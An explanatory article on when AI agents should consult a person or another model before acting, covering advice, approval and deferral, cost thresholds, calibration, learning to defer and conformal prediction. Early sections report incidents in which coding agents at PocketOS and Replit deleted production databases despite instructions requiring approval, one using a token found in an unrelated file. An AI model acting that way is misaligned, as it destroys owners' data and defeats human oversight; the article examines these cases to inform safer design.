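# Asking for a second opinion: when an AI system should consult others before acting on its own judgement

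## What it means for an AI system to ask for a second opinion

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages and running commands on a server. Many of these actions depend on a judgement that could be wrong. Before taking such an action, the agent can consult someone else or go ahead alone. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied versions of this choice since the 1950s, and it has become a practical matter now that companies let agents work on live systems.

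Suppose a small company asks a coding agent to tidy up its database. The agent finds a table of old orders that no program in the company's code mentions. The server's logs, which go back 90 days, show no use of the table, and the agent is about to delete it. Probably nobody would notice, but somebody may use the table to run a tax report by hand every January, in which case deleting it would destroy records the company cannot rebuild. Before running the command, the agent can consult a reviewer, which here means a person, another model, or a fresh copy of the same model. A query is one request to a reviewer about one decision.

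Agents have made deletions like this without asking first. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups in a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a practice copy kept separate from the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent looked for its own fix instead of stopping to ask, and found an access token in an unrelated file.

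### Advice, approval and deferral

"Is it all right to delete this table?" can be a request for any of three things.

Advice is an answer that the agent may follow or reject. The agent shows the logs to a stronger model, which replies that the table looks unused but that 90 days of logs would miss a yearly job. The agent weighs this and decides for itself whether to delete the table.

Approval is permission that an agent needs before it may act. For example, the agent proposes one change to a database table, and the database's owner says yes or no. The agent must accept a refusal even if it disagrees with the owner's reasons. Approval allows the agent to act but doesn't oblige it to, so it should still drop the plan if it then finds a script that reads the table.

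When an agent defers, it hands the decision itself to the owner and treats her answer as final. She receives the table, the logs and the options, and may pick something the agent never proposed, such as renaming the table for a month to see whether anything breaks.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly distinguish a user who serves as a consultant from one who serves as an approver. Their running example is an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent may ask a consultant what the report should look like, but it asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already chosen. They treat the user's role as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

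The kind of request also affects who is responsible for a bad result. Nobody can sue or dismiss a program, so people bear the responsibility. If the agent asked for advice and then deleted the table, the people who deployed it and let it decide are responsible for the loss. If the owner approved the deletion, she shares the responsibility. But she relied on the agent's description of the case, so much of the blame would shift back to the people who deployed it if the request left out the 90-day limit of the logs. If the agent deferred to her, the choice was hers. If it deferred to another model, whoever connected the two systems is responsible. This is the ordinary moral view, and a contract or a court may divide responsibility differently. Grigorev, a developer, told Fortune (2026) that a deletion in his work with an AI coding tool was due to "mistakes I made".

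An approval requirement also needs something to enforce it. Nolan (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The PocketOS agent had also been instructed not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler's (2026) *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. In both cases, the agent ran the command anyway. A database that blocks deletions until a person confirms them enforces approval much more reliably than written instructions to the agent.

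### Why an agent would ask

One reason to consult a reviewer is that the reviewer may judge the same evidence better. A stronger model, shown the same code and logs, might notice that the table's name matches a pattern that a reporting tool builds at runtime, so a plain text search for the name would miss the tool's use of the table.

The reviewer may instead know a fact that the agent doesn't. The accountant knows about the January report. She doesn't need to be good at databases, and more skill wouldn't make up for the agent's not knowing about the report. The user's preferences are also facts of this kind. The agent may have no way to find out whether the company would rather save storage or keep old records except by asking.

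Or the reviewer may have the authority to decide. The table belongs to the company, and somebody there has the right to say what happens to it.

The right reviewer depends on what the system needs. Another model can supply better judgement, and sometimes a missing fact, but it cannot give the owner's permission unless the owner has given it that power. The wording of the question also matters. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests models on 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. When a model working with simulated tools stopped to ask something, the experimenter always sent back the same plain go-ahead. The models went on to act after 97.5% of 120 simple requests for permission, 75.0% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33.3% of questions about timing, such as "now or after the backup?",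 which a go-ahead does not answer.

People sometimes find it hard to tell the reasons apart. The three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios for Pochampally agreed more on whether the model should act at all than on which of the other responses was right.

Even a very accurate agent can still need permission to act. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that nobody uses the table, and it is right. That doesn't settle whether it may delete the table, because the owner may want to keep an unused table for no reason that she could defend. One of Pochampally's scenario pairs shows the same distinction. The agent considers moving a meeting to 3 pm. In one version, the user has asked for the move; in the other, the user has asked only for a review of tomorrow's calendar and a report on any conflicts. The calendar and the proposed edit are identical, so the edit is equally sound in both versions,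 and only the user's instruction differs.

A defender of accuracy can reply that permission is itself something to predict. If the agent knows that the owner would say yes, asking her is a formality. In small matters people do reason this way, and Pochampally's annotators did: across the twelve pairs that varied the instruction, the share of votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user had not requested the action. The ten language models in the test treated the missing request as close to a prohibition, and their rate of acting dropped by between 78.3 and 100 percentage points. (Three students and a dozen pairs are thin evidence of what users in general would accept.)

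An AI system's prediction that someone would consent seems good enough for moving a calendar entry, which anyone can move back, but it is a much weaker basis for permanently deleting data. Asking the data's owner makes her part of the decision and lets her refuse or change her mind. If the system relies on a prediction instead and is wrong, she finds out after the data is gone. More accurate predictions make this rarer, but they don't give the system the right to take that risk for her.

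### Confidence, calibration and correlated errors

When an agent asks for a second opinion to improve its judgement, much depends on how well it knows its own reliability. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. If it is 90% confident that a table is unused, it expects to be wrong about one such table in ten.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. For a calibrated agent,

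P(answer is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*

for every value of *c*. If the agent marks 200 tables as unused with 90% confidence and about 180 of them really are, it is calibrated at that level. If only 140 are, its "90%" is worth 70%, and a rule that lets it act alone above 85% will let through far more mistakes than its designer intended. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, cite earlier findings that language models have poorly calibrated confidence and struggle to locate their own errors.

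An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to send for review. Good calibration overall can also hide overconfidence on some kinds of cases. For example, an agent might give 100 answers at 80% confidence, half about ordinary tables and half about tables that only yearly jobs use. If it gets 48 of the first 50 right and 32 of the second 50, its overall accuracy matches its confidence, but it is badly overconfident about the tables used by yearly jobs, where a mistake is likely to go unnoticed for months.

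Correlated errors are the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same cases. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give invented figures that show how this works. One judge, here the agent, is wrong 20% of the time. The other, here the reviewer, errs on 10% of the cases that the agent gets right and on 60% of those that it gets wrong. The reviewer's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, the same as the agent's. For 100 yes-or-no questions, these figures compare as follows with two judges who have the same error rates but err independently:

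| | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the reviewer right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 86% |
| Independent errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 94% |

The reviewer's agreement raises the chance that the agent is right from 80% to 94% if their errors are independent, but only to 86% if their errors are correlated. Correlated errors are an obvious concern when the reviewer is a fresh copy of the same model, since it has the same training and may well make the same mistake.

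### Where the idea comes from

The oldest line of work concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when a smudged character could be a 1 or a 7. C. K. Chow studied when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this "reject option" to his work of 1957, while a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), points to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimal rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Hendrickx and colleagues separate rejection for ambiguity, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from rejection for novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The old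 orders table could qualify for either kind of rejection.

A rejected case still needs an answer from somebody, and that person may be worse at it than the machine. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the standard method charges the same price for every rejection, no matter who deals with the case next. In their alternative, learning to defer, the model also takes account of the next decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. They imagine a program that screens for melanoma and does poorly on the kind without pigment. If the doctor does even worse on that kind, the program should give its answer despite its doubts. Montreuil and colleagues have since added the choice of what extra information to buy for the expert who will decide. (They call that information "advice", which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

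The idea of a limited supply of help comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error from rewards. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let a trained program advise a beginner program on which action to take, but only a fixed number of times. They limited the advice mainly because they hoped such programs would one day teach human students, who have limited patience and attention. In experiments with a driving task and the arcade game Pac-Man, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. One of their strategies saved advice for moments when the best available action was much better than the worst. The teacher chose when to give advice, and the student never asked for it. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, let the learner choose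 whether to explore, ask for advice, or reuse earlier advice.

A language-model agent can ask its user or another model a question in plain language in the middle of a task. Vendors now sell this as a feature. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), for example, describes a cheaper model that runs the task and consults a stronger one on decisions it cannot reasonably solve. But agents that can ask do not always do so. All ten models in Pochampally's test asked the user less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they only had to judge a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, although every task offered a way to ask. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. It is probably not an inability to follow rules, because the three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written policies applied them almost without error.

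### What a query costs

An agent has to limit how often it asks for a second opinion, partly because each query costs money. In the software tasks that Sowietzki and colleagues ran, having the stronger model do all the work cost $45.90, compared with $11.48 for the cheaper model. Each time the cheaper model consults the stronger one, it adds to the bill. A human reviewer's time usually costs more than either model.

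The delay from asking can matter more than the fee. A model asked for a second opinion may reply in seconds, but a database's owner may be asleep, and any work that depends on her answer has to wait. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set how often it checks with them, and Fortune reports that some programmers let it make more decisions on its own, partly to save time.

Queries also use up the reviewer's attention. An owner who receives three requests a week can look into each one, but with a hundred a day she may start to approve them by reflex, including the one that mattered. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this problem "approval fatigue".

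Finally, the reviewer may talk the agent out of a right answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Using the figures for correlated errors, an agent that always adopted the reviewer's answer would correct 8 mistakes in 100 cases but spoil 8 right answers, leaving it with the same 80 right answers after 100 queries. If the errors were independent, it would correct 16 and spoil 16, again with no net gain. To benefit from an equally accurate reviewer, the agent needs some way to tell when to accept the reviewer's answer over its own.

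## Deciding whether one question is worth its cost

An agent can benefit from a reviewer who is no more accurate overall if it asks only about the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose an agent judges 95% of the tables correctly in one half of a database and 65% in the other, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The reviewer is right 80% of the time in both halves. If the agent asks only about the harder half and accepts the reviewer's answers, its overall accuracy rises to 87.5%. Whether that improvement justifies the queries depends on how much harm mistakes do and how many resources the queries use.

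### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's answer is right in the present case, and *q* the probability that the reviewer would be right on the same kind of case. A wrong answer costs *L*, and a query costs *c* in fees and delay. An agent that acts alone can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. An agent that asks and adopts the reviewer's answer can expect to lose (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

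(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong decision about a table costs *L* = $500, the reviewer is right *q* = 97% of the time, and a query costs *c* = $10. If the agent is 90% likely to be right, asking saves 0.07 × $500 = $35 on average, well above the $10 query cost. If the agent is 96% likely to be right, asking saves only $5 on average, so it should act alone. The agent breaks even when its own chance of being right is *q* − *c*/*L*, which here is 95%.

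The saving is an average, and most individual queries will look like a waste afterwards. In 100 cases where the agent is 90% likely to be right, it would make 10 mistakes alone and the reviewer would make 3. Avoiding seven mistakes saves $3,500 and the queries cost $1,000, but in 90 of the cases the agent was already right.

If the reviewer is never wrong, *q* is 1 and the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. This is Chow's rule for the reject option, which Chow (1957) studied for machines that read printed characters. Statisticians usually set *L* to 1, so that *c* is a fraction of the loss from an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the program should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. The paper considers only values of *c* below 0.5, so a program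 that is less than 50% sure always declines to answer.

If a query costs $10 and an error costs $500, an agent following Chow's rule sends the reviewer every case in which it is less than 98% confident. That is too many if the reviewer is right only 97% of the time. At 96% confidence, a designer who assumes a perfect reviewer would expect a query to cut the expected cost of errors by $20, but it cuts it by only $5, which is less than the query costs. Between 97% and 98%, the agent pays $10 for an answer that is slightly less likely to be right than its own.

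The calculation doesn't apply to approval, which the agent has to request however high *p* is.

### Costly mistakes and slow replies

A more expensive mistake justifies asking at higher confidence. The table keeps the query at $10 and varies the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Ask below this confidence if the reviewer is right 97% of the time | Ask below this confidence if the reviewer is always right | Average saving at 96% confidence with the 97% reviewer |
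|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 87% | 90% | $1 |
| $500 | 95% | 98% | $5 |
| $5,000 | 96.8% | 99.8% | $50 |
| $50,000 | 96.98% | 99.98% | $500 |

An agent that is 96% sure should act alone when a mistake costs $500 but ask when it costs $5,000. Its chance of being wrong is 4% in both cases.

With the imperfect reviewer, the break-even confidence never goes above 97%, however large the loss. Above that level, the agent is more likely to be right than the reviewer, so adopting the reviewer's answer does more harm as errors become more expensive. For very expensive mistakes, the reviewer's accuracy matters much more than the fee. If an error costs $50,000 and the agent is 98% sure, the $10 reviewer is useless, but an accountant who is right 99.9% of the time would save $950 on average before her fee, so she would be worth asking even if an hour of her time cost $200.

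The cost of a query also includes waiting. If the fee is *f* and each hour of delay costs *w*, a reply that takes *t* hours costs *c* = *f* + *wt*. Suppose the fee is $10 and the delay costs $4 an hour because other work depends on the decision. The agent that is 90% sure gains $35 from asking, so it can afford to wait up to 6¼ hours. If the owner has just gone to bed and will answer in eight hours, the query costs $42, and the agent should decide alone. (If a mistake cost $5,000, the same query would save $350, and waiting until morning would clearly be right.)

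The hourly cost of waiting differs a lot between decisions. Keeping an unused database table for another week costs almost nothing, while a broken payment system loses money every minute. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accounts for this by stating Chow's rule with a separate cost *c*(*x*) for each case *x*. An agent that uses one fixed threshold for all its decisions will ask too rarely about deletions that could wait and too often about urgent repairs.

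### Advice that cannot change the action

So far we have assumed that the agent adopts whatever answer the reviewer gives, as in deferral. An agent that asks for advice can also reject the answer, so the value of asking depends on what it would do after each possible reply. If the agent would delete the table whatever the reviewer said, asking cannot improve the result.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure a table is unused, and a reviewer is right 80% of the time. The reviewer is equally accurate whether or not the table is in use, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's. Assume for now that deleting a table that is in use is as bad as keeping one that isn't. The reviewer replies only "it's in use". Either the agent is right and the reviewer wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the reviewer is right and the agent wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The agent's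 chance of being right has fallen from 90% to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, so deleting the table is still the better choice. If the reviewer had agreed, the chance would have risen to about 97%, and the agent would also have deleted the table.

In general, the agent should keep its own answer after a disagreement when

*p*(1 − *q*) > (1 − *p*)*q*,

which simplifies to *p* > *q*. A bare yes or no from a less reliable reviewer is therefore worth nothing in this setting, even if it is free. If the reviewer is the more reliable of the two, the agent should switch at every disagreement. That comes to the same thing as adopting the reviewer's answer every time, so the saving is again (*q* − *p*)*L*. (A reviewer who is nearly always wrong is an exception, because the agent can do the opposite of what they say. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study how a system can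 learn to correct answers with predictable errors.)

The reviewer's overall accuracy matters less when the reply contains more than a yes or no, such as a stated confidence. Suppose a reviewer with 80% accuracy is 98% sure in half of all cases and 62% sure in the other half, and is calibrated at both levels. The agent can adopt the confident replies and ignore the unsure ones. This raises its chance of being right from 90% to 98% in half of all cases, so if an error costs $500, the average query saves $20.

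A reason can help even when it comes from a reviewer with poor judgement, because the agent can check it. If the reviewer says that a script called "year_end" reads the table, the agent can open the script to check instead of deciding how far to trust the reviewer. A new fact, such as the accountant's January report, can also help even if she is often wrong.

The value of asking also depends on whether the reviewer's errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose half the tables in a database are in use, and a reviewer says "in use" only after finding a program that reads the table. The reviewer finds such a program for 60% of the tables in use and calls all other tables unused. It is right only 80% of the time overall, but its "in use" answers are always correct. If the agent asks about 100 tables that it is 90% sure are unused, it will be wrong about roughly 10 of them, and the reviewer will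 catch about 6 of those mistakes without introducing new ones.

Finally, the two mistakes seldom cost the same. Suppose deleting a table in use costs $5,000, while keeping an unused one costs $20 in storage. The agent should then delete a table only if it is more than 99.6% sure that nobody needs it. If it is 99.8% sure, it should delete, because deletion has an expected cost of $10 and keeping the table costs about $20. But if a reviewer who is right only 90% of the time then objects without giving a reason, the chance that the table is in use rises from 0.2% to about 1.8%. The expected cost of deletion rises to about $89, so the agent should keep the table, even though the reviewer is much less reliable than the agent. This opinion is worth about $7 on average, so the agent should buy it from a model that charges a few cents but not from a person who charges $10.

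A cheap, safe alternative can also make a query less valuable than it looks. With the same costs, an agent that is only 96% sure should keep the table, because deleting it has an expected cost of $200 and keeping it costs $19.20. A perfect answer can therefore save at most $19.20. With *L* = $5,000, the basic rule would value that answer at $200, because the rule assumes that the agent would otherwise delete the table.

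### Learning to defer

A deployed system needs values of *p* and *q* for every new case. In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases which of the two judges to use. Madras and colleagues introduced this approach and proved that the reject option is a special case of it, in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) then showed how to train such a system when there are more than two possible answers.

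The system has two parts, a classifier and a referral rule that decides whether the classifier or the reviewer should answer each case. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best referral rule sends a case to the reviewer exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. This is the basic rule with free queries, applied one case at a time. A fee is easy to add. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferring at a fixed charge β, plus α if the reviewer is wrong. Here α corresponds to *L* above, and β to *c*.

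The agent should estimate the reviewer's accuracy from the kind of case it refers. Someone who is right about 97% of all tables may be right about only 85% of the strange ones, which are mostly what an agent refers. If the agent is 90% likely to be right about such a table, adopting the reviewer's answer loses $25 on average, where the 97% figure would imply a gain of $35, and the query costs another $10. The reviewer may also be more accurate on referred cases than overall, if they have information about the specific cases that puzzle the agent.

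Real reviewers are more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing from the labels that fifty people had given each photograph in a set of small photographs in ten categories. This simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% of the time on cats and 97.8% on horses.

An experiment by Madras and colleagues shows that a system can become more accurate by learning where its reviewer is weak. One task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The reviewer was a second program with extra information, but the researchers reversed 30% of its predictions for defendants of below-average age. This left the reviewer less accurate overall than the system's own classifier. The system that learned to defer sent the reviewer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best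 combinations were more accurate than either program alone. A system with an ordinary reject option, which took no account of the reviewer, did worse at every rate of referral. The unreliable group was unusually easy to identify, since the researchers had created it with a single age cut-off.

#### Why the two parts learn together

A designer could train the classifier first, estimate the reviewer's accuracy separately, and then compare the two, but the classifier would then be fitted partly to cases that the reviewer will handle. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier too simple to do well on both. The reviewer is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may classify neither well. If it is trained together with the referral rule, the larger group can go to the reviewer and the classifier can be fitted mainly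 to the smaller one.

In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only with a setting that made the classifier disregard the cases the reviewer got right. With two other settings, it did no better. On the photographs with human labels, the jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time and the separately trained one 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone. The jointly trained system spared the annotator about half of the images, and the separately trained one about four fifths. In a test on offensive tweets with a simulated reviewer, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

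Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when the classifier is small or data are scarce. A company that rents a large language model usually cannot retrain it to suit its own accountant, but it can still train a referral rule without changing the model. This gives up the benefit of specialisation but keeps the comparison between *p* and *q*.

#### Consistent surrogate losses

Training adjusts a program's internal numbers in small steps to reduce a measure of error, called a loss. The natural loss here is the number of wrong final answers, but it is very hard to minimise directly. A tiny adjustment usually changes none of the answers, so the count doesn't show which adjustments help. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also produces the best possible decisions, given enough data and a flexible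 enough program.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The loss falls as the system gives more weight to the correct answer and, on examples the reviewer got right, to "defer". When the loss is at its minimum, the weight on each answer is proportional to that answer's probability, and the weight on "defer" is proportional to the reviewer's chance of being right. For example, suppose the two possible answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the reviewer is right with probability 0.8. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.8, gives weights of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest weight, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the answers instead have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44, and the system answers by itself. Both choices match the optimal rule.

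Training with an inconsistent surrogate loss can give a system the wrong rule for when to defer. When Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss function of Madras and colleagues to ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images kept shrinking towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant, so deferring to the reviewer always looked like the worse choice.

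#### Choosing what the reviewer gets to see

Montreuil and colleagues study a system that can buy extra information for a reviewer. The system chooses the reviewer and the information together, before it has seen the information. For a given reviewer, the information is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its price.

This can change which reviewer is best. Suppose again that an error costs $500, each reviewer charges $10, and for another $15 the agent can have somebody compile a list of the company's yearly jobs. The accountant is right 85% of the time without the list and 97% with it. A database engineer is right 93% of the time without it and 94% with it. The expected costs, including fees, are:

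| Choice | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, 90% likely to be right | $50 | – |
| Accountant | $85 | $40 |
| Engineer | $45 | $55 |

The list changes the accountant from the worst choice to the best. A system that picked a reviewer before considering information would pick the engineer and never discover that the accountant with the list was a better choice.

Training a system to choose both the reviewer and the information can go wrong. Montreuil and colleagues examine a natural-looking surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the reviewer by a loss for choosing the information. In their example, one reviewer costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The first reviewer without extra information has the lowest cost. But one version of the surrogate scores each reviewer by twice the square root of the product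 of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second. The 0.90 raises the first reviewer's score even though nobody would use that option.

Their own method avoids this error and had the lowest average cost at every price they tried, in both fact-checking and fraud detection. The margins were small. At one price in the fact-checking task, for example, its average cost was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the standard alternative. The researchers calculated these figures on the same data they used to tune their settings, so the advantage could be smaller on new cases.

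### Finding *L*, *q* and *p*

To use any of these rules, a designer needs agreement among the people involved on how bad an error would be, a measure of the reviewer's accuracy on the referred cases, and a calibrated agent. Designers rarely have all three.

People in the same company can disagree about *L* by a factor of ten. The founder may count a lost table as $500 of staff time, while the accountant counts it as a $5,000 tax penalty. When the agent is 96% sure and the reviewer is right 97% of the time, a $10 query is worth it only if an error costs more than $1,000, so the agent should ask under the accountant's estimate but not the founder's. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that cost information is usually missing in practice, and proposes limiting the share of cases the classifier declines to decide instead. A limit is easier to agree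 on, but it still implies a cost for errors. If it means that the agent stops asking at 93% confidence, the company is in effect assuming that an error costs $10/0.04 = $250.

A single figure for *L* also leaves out who is harmed. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When a referral rule sent each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right, the gap grew to 0.45. A designer who counted only total errors would not notice this increase.

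The reviewer's accuracy is hard to measure because there are rarely many past referrals with a known right answer. Suppose a reviewer has handled 50 and was right on 48. The 95% confidence interval for *q* then runs from about 86% to 99.5%. For an agent that is 90% sure, asking is worthwhile if *q* is above 92%, so this record isn't enough to decide whether to ask. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many reviewers, on the grounds that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling gives a larger sample, but the agent can't learn from it whether a particular accountant knows about the January report.

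An error in *p* can be more expensive. Suppose the agent reports 96% confidence on 100 tables but is right about only 90. Under the rule, it acts alone, and its 10 mistakes cost $5,000. If it had asked about all 100, the fees and the reviewer's 3 mistakes would have cost $2,500. Now suppose the agent reports 90% but is right about 96. It asks every time and spends $2,500, but acting alone would have cost $2,000. With these figures, overconfidence wastes five times as much as underconfidence of the same size.

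To make the right choice, the agent only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. If that point is 95%, the agent should make the same choice whether it is 97% or 99% sure. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore train classifiers to judge only which side of the break-even point a case falls on, without estimating probabilities. This works well when the break-even point is the same for every decision. An agent whose decisions range from renaming a file to deleting a database has a different break-even point for each, so it still needs confidence estimates that are accurate over a wide range, or another signal that can replace them.

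Moving the threshold can correct for an agent that is equally overconfident everywhere, but the error often differs between kinds of case. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that in some cases no single threshold can fix this. They propose a separate threshold for each category. When they sorted the pixels of optical and radar remote-sensing images into five kinds of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at the rejection rates they compared, up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

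This problem affects the agent that gave 80% confidence to every table but was right about 96% of ordinary tables and 64% of those used by yearly jobs. With a break-even point of 95%, it should ask only about the tables used by yearly jobs. Since it reports 80% for both kinds, any single threshold makes it ask about all of them or none. Separate thresholds would solve this if the agent could tell which tables the yearly jobs use, but it usually doesn't know that.

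## Recognising the moments to ask

An agent that reports 80% confidence about every table needs some other sign that a particular table is risky. Designers can choose among five kinds of signal. Each would catch some of the mistakes in a database clean-up and miss others:

| Signal | The agent asks when | A mistake this catches | A mistake this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | it gives its answer a low probability | Two tables have similar names, and the agent is unsure which one the user means | The agent is 97% sure that nobody uses a table, but the tax report needs it |
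| Disagreement among repeated answers | several attempts at the same question give different answers | The agent wrongly calls a table unused in six attempts out of ten | All ten attempts rely on the same 90 days of logs |
| Distance from familiar cases | the case is unlike those it has handled before | The agent misreads a table in a format it has never met | A table in use looks just like fifty unused ones |
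| Missing or conflicting information | it lacks a fact it needs, or two sources contradict each other | One document says to keep orders for two years, another for seven | Nothing in the files hints at a January report |
| Fixed rules by type of action | the action is on a list, such as deletions, public posts and large payments | The agent is sure about a deletion, but wrong | The agent renames a column, which isn't on the list, and breaks the report |

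Asking a language model how sure it is gives one measure of its confidence, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words give another. Both measures tend to fall when the evidence fits several answers, but a fact the model has never seen doesn't lower either of them.

Good calibration makes confident errors rarer but doesn't remove them. Suppose a calibrated agent is 97% confident in each of 800 decisions. It will get about 24 wrong, and it can't tell which ones from its confidence alone. Catching them all by asking would take 800 queries, or about 33 per mistake. At $10 a query, that is about $330 per mistake, which is too much to spend to prevent a misnamed file but a small price for preventing the loss of tax records.

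Repeating a question can expose answers that depend on chance or on the wording of the prompt, but a mistake that comes from the evidence or the model's training is likely to recur each time. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) put the same planning question to a language model with 20 different prompts. In some scenarios, none of the 20 attempts chose the right option, so estimating probabilities by counting answers gave that option a probability of zero. The method also took 20 times as much computing.

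Distance from familiar cases can catch a confident error, because a model may be very sure about something unlike anything it has handled. But many unusual cases are harmless, and the agent will ask about those too. (Rules based on familiarity can also come with guarantees, which matter most when mistakes cannot be undone.)

Fixed rules ignore confidence altogether, so they catch a confident error as easily as any other, provided the action is on the list. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. Rules this broad produce a lot of queries. A narrower rule could be much cheaper. In a sample of about a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI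 agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A rule that covered only those would produce about 8 queries per 1,000 actions. (Claude classified the actions, so the figure is an estimate.)

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A designer who uses confidence as a signal has to decide how low it must be before the agent asks. If the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, the break-even point from the cost calculation will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead sets the threshold using cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a 2023 system in which a language model plans a robot's next step.

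In one of their examples, a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores. The method has four steps:

1. Collect *N* cases in which people have marked the right option. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
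2. Choose an error target ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. In a new case, compute 1 minus the model's probability for every option, and keep each option for which the result is no higher than the threshold.
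4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 25%. If the model assigns 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the model assigns 80% to the metal bowl and 12% to the plastic one, the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

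If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the threshold keeps the right option. This holds no matter how poor the model's probabilities are.

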